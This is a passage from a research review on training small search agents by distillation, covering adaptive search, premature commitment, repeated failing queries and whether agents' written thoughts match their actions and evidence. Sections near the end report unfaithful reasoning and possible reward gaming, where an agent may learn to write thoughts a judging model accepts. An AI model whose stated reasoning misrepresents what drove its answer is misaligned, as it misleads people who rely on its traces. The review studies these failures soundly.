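The extra searches slowed Liu and colleagues' student only slightly, to about 3.1 seconds per question, compared with 2.7 for the ordinary student and 10.3 for the teacher. But every search also called the 32-billion-parameter summarizer, and a commercial search engine would charge for each query. For an agent that mostly receives easy questions, the extra computation and fees could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

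A student that always searches also depends more on what it finds, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable search results. They tested one kind of bad evidence by giving the summarizer similar but irrelevant passages, which could lead it to write false summaries. The always-search students lost 4.8 points, compared with 18.7 for the ordinary distilled student and 15.3 for the undistilled model. This may be because looking up more facts gives a student more chances to notice a result that does not fit the others. The test covered only accidental errors, and a web page written to deceive could be harder to detect.

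#### Learning when to search

Other researchers have trained models to search adaptively through reinforcement learning. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, reward each decision according to the model's own reliability. During training, the model writes its next conclusion several times, and the software measures how probable the model finds its own words. A curve fitted beforehand converts that measure into an expected accuracy, R. The two kinds of decision then earn different rewards:

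reward for not searching = R − b

reward for searching = R(with the evidence) − R(without it)

Here b is a fixed reference level for the model. The model does better to answer without searching when it is likely to be right already, and to search when the results make it more reliable.

The trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 65.9%, against 61.2% for a model rewarded only for correct answers and formatting. This suggests that small models can learn something about the limits of their knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.3%, 2.1 points above the best earlier method. It made 20.9% fewer searches than that method on single-step questions but 6.6% more on multi-hop ones.

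Those search counts fit the Always-Search Policy better than they first appear to, because Liu and colleagues tested only multi-hop and other difficult questions, where the adaptive model also searched more. It saved searches on simple questions, which their tests did not include.

An adaptive agent can also decline to answer. *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) trains models to choose between memory, evidence, both or neither, depending on which is reliable. It measures unreliability as the share of answers that are neither correct nor an admission of ignorance. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this share was 47.6%, compared with 64.3% for an earlier method that had the same four options. The measure counts admitting ignorance the same as answering correctly, so a lower share does not necessarily mean more correct answers. The trained agents still searched unnecessarily at times. One made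 ten searches for the name of a navy that the question had mentioned.

### Searching only to confirm a guess

Requiring a search does not prevent guessing. The student in the Corran Head trace did search, but only for a man it had already decided on. This is premature commitment, which *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) defines as accepting a claim, favouring a hypothesis, rejecting an alternative or drafting a conclusion before there is enough evidence. In the paper's tests of a research agent running on GPT-4o, later evidence overturned 31.7% of the claims the agent had accepted. When the agent started from the least plausible of five candidate beliefs, the figure rose to 46.4%. Software that blocked risky commitments and reversed those that later proved wrong cut the two figures to 13.1% and 20.2%, without any training.

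Large models also guess when they should search, so a student can learn this from its teacher. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where agents' queries came from on BrowseComp-Plus. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, the agents used it less than a third of the time.

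The same study then removed all the supporting documents from the collection. Without tools, six models had correctly answered an average of 26.1% of the questions, given four attempts each. When they searched the reduced collection, the average fell to 6.2%. Some of the drop may reflect misleading evidence, because the collection still held documents chosen to look relevant. Even so, the models often abandoned correct answers when they could not find support for them.

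An agent that settles on an answer early may still be right. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a 70-billion-parameter agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal activations between runs. After four steps, the activations could be just as similar across runs on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right. A developer therefore can't identify bad commitments from how quickly an agent settles. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) tests for them more directly by checking whether an agent spends at least half of its tool calls on the same wrong answer, but this requires knowing the right one.

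### Selecting traces that explore first

In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that separate successful searches from premature commitments. They labelled each failed trace by the earliest stage at which it became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures began while the agent was still choosing a direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA. This could also explain why always searching did not help on BrowseComp-Plus, since extra searches in the wrong direction help little.

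They define two measures for a trace with N queries. The candidate-targeted investment rate (CIR) is the share of queries that investigate something specific, such as a named person or event, instead of just repeating the clues. The search-direction switch rate (SSR) measures how often the agent changes direction:

CIR = (queries about a specific candidate) / N

SSR = (T − 1) / N

T is the number of unbroken runs of queries in the same direction. Suppose a question asks about a lighthouse that replaced a beacon wrecked in a storm. An agent makes two queries using only the clues, then two about Corran Head, then two about Marrick Point. Its CIR is 4/6, or 0.67. It has three runs, so T is 3 and its SSR is 2/6, or 0.33.

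On BrowseComp, agents succeeded most often when both measures were high. They succeeded 25% of the time with a high CIR and a low SSR, which suggests an agent stuck on one candidate, and 26% of the time with a low CIR and a high SSR. Naming candidates early is therefore not a fault as long as the agent doesn't get stuck on them.

Zhou and colleagues then used the measures to choose training data. They started with 80,000 traces from LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, and ranked them by

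Q = 0.2 × SSR + 0.8 × CIR

They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B on all 80,000 traces and another on the top 10,000. On BC-small, a subset of BrowseComp, the second copy did as well as the first or slightly better. They also tested both copies on AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that need no searching. The first copy scored 26.7% and the second 43.3%, a difference of five problems. Training on search traces can evidently damage other abilities, and the smaller set did less damage.

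It is unclear how much the selection contributed, because Zhou and colleagues did not train a third copy on 10,000 randomly chosen traces. Training on fewer traces usually changes a model less, which alone could explain the better mathematics score. A random sample might also have done equally well on BC-small.

The formula also does not quite select the traces that the researchers recommend. The lighthouse trace with two candidates scores 0.60. A trace in which all six queries are about Corran Head has a CIR of 1 and an SSR of 0, so it scores 0.80 and ranks higher, although it shows the fixation that the researchers want to avoid. Multiplying the two measures would give that trace a score of zero.

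Another problem for small students is that CIR doesn't measure where a candidate came from. The student's single query about Thomas Hale also has a CIR of 1, even though the student invented his connection with the lighthouse. A filter meant to discourage guessing would have to check whether earlier evidence had suggested the candidate, or whether the agent was treating the name as a possibility it still had to test.

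## Why do students repeat searches that have failed?

A student that has learned to search can still get stuck. In this invented trace, it is looking for the town where the designer of the Corran Head lighthouse grew up:

| Step | Thought | Action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the town where the designer grew up. | Search: Corran Head lighthouse designer childhood town | "Corran Head is a fishing village with a lighthouse." |
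| 2 | The result does not name the town. Search again. | Search: Corran Head lighthouse designer home town | "Corran Head is a fishing village with a lighthouse." |
| 3 | The town is still missing. Try another search. | Search: Corran Head lighthouse designer town of childhood | "Corran Head is a fishing village with a lighthouse." |

The student searches for two facts at once, finds neither, and then changes only the wording of the query. A good teacher would search for the designer's name first. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour stagnation in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*. They show a 1.7-billion-parameter student doing much the same on a HotpotQA question.

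### How small errors add up

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student only on situations that the teacher reached. When the student searches on its own, one bad query can lead to a situation that no training trace contains, where its next step is more likely to be bad too.

If a student makes an error in 2% of its steps, the chance that a trace of n steps has no errors is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty. If the first error ruins that step and every later one, the student loses an average of 1.0 step out of ten or 18.8 out of fifty, so making the trace five times as long increases the number of lost steps about 18 times.

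Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of an attempt with T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the student chooses differently from the teacher in a situation the teacher reaches. The student can make an error at any of the T steps, and each error can spoil up to T steps, so errors raise J by at most T²ε. For some tasks, the cost does grow with the square of the number of steps.

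This is a worst case because it assumes the student never recovers. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the teacher takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. A useless search normally wastes one step and leaves some irrelevant text in the context, so u should be small. With u = 1, a 2% error rate over fifty steps adds at most one step.

But in this second bound, ε is the student's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and training on the teacher's traces does not control that rate. A student that responds to a failed search by repeating it has a high error rate just when it needs to recover, so it cannot yet recover from mistakes that the teacher could.

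Later theory is more favourable to plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the logarithmic loss that supervised fine-tuning uses. They show that the amount of training data needed does not have to grow with the number of steps when the total reward has a fixed range, as it does if only the final answer counts. Their main results assume that the student can match the teacher's behaviour exactly, which is doubtful for a student hundreds of times smaller.

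### Showing the student how to recover

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a remedy. The student first trains on the teacher's traces, then makes its own attempts. For each situation the student reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken. These corrections are added to the training set, and the student repeats the cycle of training and attempts. In the Corran Head trace, the teacher might respond to the first useless result with the query "Corran Head lighthouse designer", so the student would learn what to do after that particular failure. Under certain assumptions, the extra error then grows in proportion to T rather than T².

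*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to software repair. The teacher takes some of the turns at first, so that early attempts have some chance of success, and takes fewer as training goes on. A student with 4 billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3% of the test problems, against 22.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.4% after on-policy distillation. A student with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8%, against 23.4% after fine-tuning and 26.2% after distillation.

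The evidence that DAgger prevented loops is weaker. Li and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. Among the 4-billion-parameter student's runs that never submitted a solution, 30.5% were stuck in a loop after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 22.7% after DAgger. Only about ten runs ended without a submission under each method, so the difference is roughly one run.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, used a simpler variant. The student starts each attempt, the teacher takes over at a random turn, and the student trains only on the teacher's part of the successful attempts. To measure how far students drift from the teacher, they also converted each attempt's history into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between student and teacher rose sharply from about turn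 10 to turn 30, then kept rising.

Training on a mixture of these corrected traces and ordinary ones raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score from 31.2% to 40.0%, while training on a similar number of ordinary traces alone raised it to 36.0%. Loops remained common, accounting for 58.0% of the runs without a submission before this training and 53.7% after it.

In the experiments with a 7-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of the successful traces were repetitive. These traces passed the software tests, but they either took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. Training with them included lowered the student's score from 13.3% to 11%, while training without them raised it to 17%.

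### Measuring stagnation

DAgger has to call the teacher again for every situation the student reaches. Cao and colleagues instead compare the student's attempts with traces the teacher has already made. Their teacher, GPT-4.1, attempted 3,000 questions each from HotpotQA and MATH, and the researchers kept the traces with correct answers. The eight students came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

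They score each step's thought and action for similarity to earlier steps, from 0 to 1, in three ways:

- **Wording.** The score is the highest ROUGE-L overlap with any earlier step. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The first two Corran Head queries have six words each and share five in order, so the queries alone would score 5/6, or 0.83.
- **Meaning.** A separate model turns each step into a list of numbers, and the score is the highest cosine similarity to an earlier step. This can catch a repeated idea in different words.
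- **Judgment.** GPT-5.4 reads the trace and rates how far each step repeats a failed strategy.

The three scores agree closely, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98 for the Qwen students. But a high score doesn't always indicate a fault. To find out which of two films has the older director, an agent may need two searches that differ only in the director's name. Cao and colleagues therefore look mainly at the gap between the student's and teacher's scores.

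Another possible test is whether a search returns anything new. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) defines a search loop as at least five similar queries in a row that retrieve no new content, after which the agent runs out of turns or answers from what it had found before the loop. An agent that really does repeat itself can still complete its task. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an agent repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks in a text game but still completed 14 of those 44.

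The fine-tuned students stagnated more than GPT-4.1, and the gap was larger for smaller students and at later steps, where the wording score sometimes came close to 0.9. Part of the rise at later steps comes from the measurement itself, because each new step has more earlier steps to resemble, and only unfinished attempts, including the stuck ones, reach the later steps.

The students stagnated about as badly on 1,000 of their own training questions as on new ones, so unfamiliar questions can't be the main cause. Even on a familiar question, a student can make a query that the teacher never made and then have no example of how to continue. Updating all of a student's weights, instead of only the small set that LoRA adds, did not help.

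### Penalizing the student's own loops

Progress-Aware Distillation starts with a student that has already trained on the teacher's traces. The student attempts each training question once. The software averages the stagnation scores over the steps of its trace and subtracts the teacher's average for the same question. This gap, ΔS, and the student's answer determine a margin:

f = c₀ [α max(0, ΔS) + (1 − α)W]

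W is 1 if the student's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The constant c₀ sets the overall size of the margin, and α, normally 0.5, sets the relative weight of stagnation and correctness. Suppose c₀ and α are both 0.5, and the average stagnation is 0.6 for the student and 0.2 for the teacher. The margin is then 0.35 if the student's answer is wrong and 0.10 if it is right.

Training next makes the teacher's trace more probable relative to the student's, using the loss

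L = −log σ(β(ℓ_T − ℓ_S) − f) + λL_SFT

Here ℓ_T and ℓ_S are the average log-probabilities per token that the student gives to the teacher's trace and to its own, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). β scales the difference between ℓ_T and ℓ_S. With a larger margin, ℓ_T must exceed ℓ_S by more before the loss becomes small. The last term is the ordinary supervised loss, weighted by λ, which keeps the teacher's trace probable. Without it, training could increase the difference while making both traces less probable.

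The margin changes the strength of the correction only moderately. When the two traces are equally probable per token, the strength is proportional to σ(f), which is 0.59 for the stuck, wrong trace in the example and 0.50 for a correct trace with no excess stagnation. Good student traces therefore still receive about 85% of the penalty given to the stuck, wrong one. A wrong answer adds as much to the margin as the largest possible stagnation gap.

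The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA, where the teacher scored 71.0%, and the share of searches that returned the same set of passages as an earlier search:

| Student | Accuracy, fine-tuning only | Accuracy, Progress-Aware | Repeated results, fine-tuning only | Repeated results, Progress-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 66.6% | 70.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.6% | 65.0% | 19.4% | 6.5% |
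| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.0% | 55.4% | 28.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6% | 69.2% | 14.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6% | 67.0% | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.2% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.2% | 66.4% | 18.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.2% | 46.8% | 45.1% | 6.7% |

Across all students and tests, the average number of tokens per question fell by 20.7%, from 16,206 to 12,847, and the average number of turns fell from 4.1 to 3.7. For all eight students, a larger share of searches also found a new relevant passage. This increase is better evidence of progress than a lower stagnation score, because the training penalizes stagnation directly but never uses the list of relevant passages.

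The main results have no error bars, and each HotpotQA score comes from 500 questions, so a 4-point gain for one student could be partly luck. Cao and colleagues also chose training settings by their scores on the HotpotQA and MATH tests, which can inflate the results on those tests. The gains on 2WikiMultiHopQA are more convincing because the team did not use that test to choose settings. All eight students improved on it, by 3.0 to 10.6 points.

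### What the ablations show

Each part of the loss seems to contribute. When the loss had a fixed margin and no supervised term, two of the three students tested did worse than after fine-tuning alone. Restoring the supervised term while keeping the margin fixed beat fine-tuning but did not beat the full method. Comparing the student's trace with the teacher's therefore helps even when the size of the penalty doesn't depend on stagnation.

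The best value of α is harder to establish. On HotpotQA, the Qwen3 4B student scored 67.6% when the margin depended only on correctness, 66.8% with a quarter of the weight on stagnation, 70.8% with half and 69.4% with all of it. This uneven pattern suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise.

A second round of training helped some students. Llama 3.2 3B improved on MATH from 55.5% to 58.6% after one round and 61.2% after two, while its average wording score fell from 0.68 to 0.57 and then 0.35. Two further rounds made little difference.

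Cao and colleagues also trained students on their own correct attempts, without penalizing the bad ones. This did not raise average accuracy in any of the four settings, and it increased stagnation in all of them. On MATH, the Llama 3.1 8B student's wording score rose from 0.64 to 0.77, whereas Progress-Aware Distillation lowered it to 0.30.

### Why simpler remedies barely help

A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the model has already written. At strengths of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the fine-tuned Qwen3 4B student scored 66.2%, 65.6% and 61.6% on HotpotQA, compared with 66.6% without a penalty. Penalising repeated words does not directly address the faulty plan behind a query. A student can replace "home town" with "birthplace" and still search for two facts at once. The penalty also discourages "Corran Head" and "lighthouse", which a better query would have to include.

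Shortening the teacher's traces did no better. Cao and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 its own successful traces of four or more steps and asked it to solve the same questions more concisely, which cut the average from 4.98 steps to 2.65. The Qwen student trained on these shorter traces scored 66.4%. Shorter traces probably contain fewer examples of recovering from a failed search. GPT-4.1 had also just read the results of its earlier searches, so it could go straight to queries that a student without those results would have no reason to choose.

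Blocking exact repeats can stop a loop without solving the task. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested a model with half a billion parameters on 24 simulated office tasks. Preventing the model from writing any call that had already failed cut exact repeats from 31% of failed actions to 8%, but the share of tasks it solved stayed at 42%. Deleting failed calls from the context raised repeats to 80%. The model always chose the most probable next token, so given the same context again, it made the same call.

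### Do loops need accumulated errors?

Students can loop without using any tools. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive text units appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 30% of its responses, while its 32-billion-parameter teacher looped in 4%. A perfect copy would loop as rarely as the teacher, so they attribute the gap to errors in what the student learned.

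One such error occurs when making progress is harder to learn than going back. Suppose that after a useless search, the teacher tries a new approach 70% of the time and rephrases the old query 30% of the time. There are five possible new approaches, and the student can't tell which one suits the question. It therefore learns to give each approach a probability of 14% and rephrasing 30%. With greedy decoding, it rephrases every time, although the teacher usually tries something new. Pipis and colleagues produced this kind of loop in small models trained on a path-finding puzzle with the same probabilities.

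Loops also occurred when the choices were equally easy. The model became slightly more likely to choose one path and returned to it after each failure. Training on traces that favoured untried paths removed these loops, which suggests that teacher models should visibly change approach after a failed search.

In this account, a loop can begin without a build-up of earlier mistakes, though repetition makes it harder for the student to stop. In the classical account, students repeat searches because earlier mistakes have put them in unfamiliar situations. Both accounts are consistent with stagnation on the training questions. To distinguish between them, researchers could place a student in the teacher's own context just after a failed search. If the student still repeats the query, unfamiliar situations are not the whole explanation.

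A third explanation, from Gumaan, is that models copy failed calls because those calls appear in their context. In six models of 0.135 to 1.7 billion parameters, each choosing among four possible calls, adding a failed call and its error message to the context raised the probability of repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message. These models had no special training on agent traces, so loops can arise without distillation. Larger models loop too. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that kept calling a search tool after it had stopped working, giving a new justification each time.

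Greedy decoding makes loops worse. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed mathematics attempts by two distilled students and measured the share in which the student kept returning to a line of reasoning it had already rejected. Switching from greedy decoding to random sampling lowered that share from 83% to 48% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and from 52% to 38% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Pipis and colleagues found that randomness reduces loops but leaves responses longer than the teacher's, because the student still gives too little probability to the steps that make progress. Cao and colleagues used greedy decoding for all their agents, so ordinary random sampling might reduce both the stagnation they measured and the benefit of removing it.

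## Do the student's thoughts and evidence explain its answers?

An agent stuck in a loop can write a new reason for every repeated search, so a sensible thought doesn't guarantee a sensible action. This matters to anyone who reads a student's trace to decide whether to trust its answer. Training on the teacher's thoughts may make a student more accurate even if the student's own thoughts are false. A student may write thoughts that match its searches and still answer from memory. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether thoughts help in training, whether a student's thoughts match its actions, and whether its answer depends on the evidence it found.

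### Do the teacher's thoughts help the student learn?

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, tested this with agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. Their teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, generated 3,000 tasks on six self-hosted sites, including a forum, a shop and a map, and attempted them. It then judged its own attempts, using notes on the expected outcome that it had written with each task. Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B, a student with 9 billion parameters, on the 2,322 traces that Gemini judged successful.

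On 381 tasks from WebArena, a test that people wrote for the same sites, training raised the student's success rate from 31.0% to 41.5%. A model three times the student's size also scored 41.5% without this training, and the teacher scored 51.2%. The student also improved by 5.4 to 18.2 points on four other tests of website tasks.

Lù and Reddy also trained copies of the student on the same traces with the thoughts cut short or removed. The original thoughts averaged about 1,000 characters.

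| Thoughts in the training traces | WebArena tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |
| (Student before training) | 31.0% |

Most of the gain depended on the thoughts. Training without them added only about 10 solved tasks, and including the complete thoughts added another 30. The additional 30 probably reflect two benefits, because a student trained without thoughts misses the teacher's reasoning and also learns to act without writing thoughts of its own, so it cannot use them to work through a task.

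More surprisingly, students trained on shortened thoughts did worse than those trained on none. Lù and Reddy suggest that thoughts cut off in the middle teach the student to write incoherent reasoning, but the evidence for this is thin. The student trained on thoughts cut to 500 characters solved only 10 fewer tasks than the one trained on none, which could be chance, though the gap of 26 tasks for 250-character thoughts is less likely to be. Cutting a thought also removes its end, where a model usually decides what to do, so the missing decision may matter more than the broken sentence.

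Another of their results supports the second explanation. When the teacher had a larger thinking budget, its visible thoughts were complete and no longer than before, yet a student trained on them scored only 24.4%. Lù and Reddy think the teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote down a summary. If so, a coherent thought can still be poor training data because it leaves out the reasoning behind the action. The actions in those traces also differed, so the thoughts may not be the only cause of the low score. Training one student on short but complete thoughts, and another on only the last 250 characters of each thought, would help show which explanation is right.

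### Better answers, worse reasons

A student's thoughts can contain more factual errors even as its answers improve. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter student on a DeepSeek model's worked solutions to medical exam questions. Training raised the student's accuracy from 74.7% to 84.4%, scored on its most common answer across 64 attempts at each question. But the share of individual reasoning steps that a language model judged to contain a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher's steps.

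A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found the same order, with errors in 27.4% of the student's steps before training, 40.7% after it, and 2.4% of the teacher's steps. Wrong answers don't explain the rise, because the error rate also went from 22.1% to 37.5% on questions that the student got right both before and after training.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a multiple-choice answer does little to constrain the explanation. The student can learn which option to prefer, and how a medical explanation sounds, without learning the facts that belong in it. The effect disappeared on a set of school science questions with short explanations, and it reversed for a weaker student, Mistral-7B, whose reasoning and answers both improved.

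These students had no search tool. A student with one can copy its facts from the evidence, which should help, but a short answer such as "Port Ellery" constrains the thoughts that lead to it just as little.

### Where thoughts and actions come apart

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, checked three links in the traces of search agents: whether each query followed from the thought before it, whether each thought made proper use of the evidence just retrieved, and whether the last thought contained the final answer. A language model judged the first two, and a text match checked the third. The table gives results on HotpotQA for three 7-billion-parameter agents, which had learned to search by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers:

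| Agent | Exact match | Query follows thought | Thought uses evidence | Answer appears in thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

DeSA answered almost as many questions correctly as Search-R1, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the thoughts can be trusted. For all three agents, the connection between the evidence and the next thought was the weakest. Some of these failures were omissions rather than false statements. For example, one version of Search-R1 often went straight to its next query without discussing the documents, and the judge counted that as a failure.

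Zhou and colleagues then added a small reward for thoughts that used the evidence. Across seven question sets, the share of such thoughts rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. But the same model judged the thoughts for both the reward and the final score, so the agent may partly have learned to write thoughts that this model accepts.

Specialized training can also weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its evidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) found that base models' reasoning matched the available evidence better than Search-R1's did.

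A similar pattern appears in poker. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) asked models to estimate their chances, restate a betting rule, announce a decision and then act. Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted its announced decision only 0.7% of the time, but in one run 13.9% of its decisions contradicted the rule and the numbers it had just written down.

Wang also shows that a crude measurement can easily exaggerate the problem. A program that inferred the decision from phrases in the free text put the mismatch between decision and action at 22% to 26%, largely because it picked up options the model had only considered. A search agent may likewise mention several possible queries in its thought before choosing one.

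Thoughts do influence actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers took the beginning of an agent's reasoning about one decision in a simple grid world and inserted it into another decision, and the agent's action followed the inserted reasoning. A false thought can therefore lead a student to act wrongly, as well as mislead anyone reading it.

### Thoughts about pages that are not there

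Editing a trace before training can break the link between its evidence and its thoughts. *WebClipper* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shortens traces to make agents more efficient. A language model breaks each trace into actions and pieces of information, and records which actions produced each piece and which later actions used it. Software then works back from the answer and deletes every step that did not contribute to it.

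In their example, an agent looking for the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics opens a page about the 2019 prize by mistake. Pruning deletes that visit, but the next thought still reads, "The previous page was about the 2019 prize." A student trained on the shortened trace could learn to report failed visits that never happened.

WebClipper therefore rewrites a thought only where pruning has brought together two steps that were not adjacent in the original trace. A second model takes the remaining trace, the deleted steps and the old thought as input, and writes three replacements that should not mention the deleted evidence. The software keeps the one to which the agent being trained assigns the highest probability. In the Nobel example, the new thought is that the search returned relevant results, followed by a proposal to open the page on the 2020 prize.

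The published instructions for the rewriting model partly contradict this aim. One instruction is to include the reasoning from failed attempts that were deleted, and the next is to add nothing that is absent from the remaining trace. The model also has access to what the deleted steps revealed, so its replacement thoughts have the same weakness as other thoughts written after the fact.

An agent with 30 billion parameters, retrained on its own shortened traces, made 21% fewer tool calls across four tests with about the same accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on shortened traces also made fewer calls, and its accuracy rose on three tests and barely changed on the fourth. When Wang and colleagues rewrote every thought without showing the rewriting model the earlier context, performance collapsed, but that experiment changed two things at once. Invented evidence is a plausible result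 of careless pruning, but they did not count how often an agent refers to a page it never opened. It would be fairly simple to list every earlier page or failed attempt that a student's thoughts mention and check whether each one is in the trace.

### Removing evidence to see what changes

A trace shows that some evidence arrived before the answer, but not that the answer depended on it. To test this, researchers can change the evidence and rerun the rest of the attempt. In the Marrick Point trace, they could delete the sentence that names Ada Thornbury. If the student's next query still contains her name, the name came from the student's memory or a guess. They could also replace her name with an invented one, such as Ruth Calder, and see whether the student searches for Calder instead.

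Replacing evidence is often a better test than deleting it, because deletion can miss evidence that the student used. For example, if two passages name Thornbury, deleting either one doesn't change the answer.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used deletion on a large scale. Their agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model working from a prompt, could search Wikipedia up to four times per question and read up to ten passages each time. They took a sample of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, deleted one passage at a time, and replayed the attempt from that point. This gave 23,322 comparisons, each with a score:

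U = A + Q + T

A measures how much worse the final answer became without the passage, Q measures how much worse the next query's results became, and T measures how many extra turns the agent needed. Each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A deletion that changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, so a score above 1.4 means the passage helped.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared this score with a conventional measure of usefulness, which is whether the passage alone helps a model answer the question. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. In 35.7% of cases, the passage helped the agent but was no use by itself. They call such passages bridge evidence. For example, one question was about the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming Linda Lingle as governor did not mention her party, but it gave the agent the name to search for next.

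The example is convincing, but the 35.7% figure is much less so. Only 3.3% of the passages were useful by themselves, and 36.9% scored above 1.4. If the two measures were unrelated, about 35.6% of passages (0.967 × 0.369) would still score above 1.4 without being useful by themselves, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge. They put more weight on a second version, which uses search-ranking scores as the conventional measure and finds 27.2%, but the same calculation for that version gives 27.1%.

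Random noise would also produce a correlation near zero. Removing any passage, even an irrelevant one, can lead a model to run a different series of searches. The typical deletion had no effect, and on average deletions made the answers very slightly better. The paper reports no control for this noise, such as swapping one irrelevant passage for another, so it is unclear how many of the passages that scored above 1.4 really mattered.

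Their other main result is that names that set the relevant passages apart from the others reached the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. This suggests that the agent selects useful names from what it reads. But the paper doesn't describe excluding names that were already in the question, which would tend to appear in both the relevant passages and the next query. Names in bridge passages also reached the next query less often than names in passages that the study classed as useless (3.2% against 4.5%), which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to the many unimportant names in bridge passages.

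An answer can clearly depend on the evidence and still be wrong. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) gave search agents true passages that answered a slightly different question, and the agents often gave the answer to that question instead. For example, if the Marrick Point lighthouse had replaced an older one, an accurate passage about the older lighthouse's designer could lead an agent to the wrong town. Telling the agents to check every condition in the question reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

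### Reading a student's trace

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested students that had learned from a teacher's search traces. Jiang and colleagues tested distilled students, but without search. Lù and Reddy measured how many tasks their students completed, but not whether the students' thoughts were true.

*Search, Do not Guess* comes closest to testing whether distilled search students use their evidence. Irrelevant passages hurt its always-search students much less than the ordinary one. But a small loss could mean either that the student recognized the bad evidence or that it ignored the evidence altogether. Replacing a key name in good evidence would distinguish the two, because only a student that uses its evidence would change its answer to match the new name.

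Until someone runs such tests, a reader checking a student's work should treat the thoughts as claims to verify and start with the evidence, because the student did not write it. For the lighthouse question, the reader needs to find one passage showing that Thornbury designed this lighthouse and another showing that the same Thornbury grew up in Port Ellery. If a name appears in a thought or query before it appears in the question or any evidence, the student supplied it from memory or made it up. If a thought mentions an earlier page, the reader should check that the page is in the evidence. If another model summarized the pages, the reader has to open the originals.

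Hedging in the student's thoughts is not much help in spotting its errors. Jiang and colleagues found that hedged steps were more likely to be wrong than confident ones, but the student hedged about as often after training as before, even though its error rate had risen by about 20 points.

This kind of check can show that the evidence supports an answer, which is enough for someone who needs only that answer. But it can't show that the student relied on the evidence, so it is a poor guide to how the student will do on the next question. Citations have the same limit, because a student may cite a passage that supports a claim it took from memory. The agent in *Bridge Evidence* had to cite its documents by number, so researchers could compare the documents it cited with those whose removal changed its answer. *Bridge Evidence* does not report that comparison, which would be worth making for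 distilled students too.

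## Does it help if the teacher grades the student's own searches?

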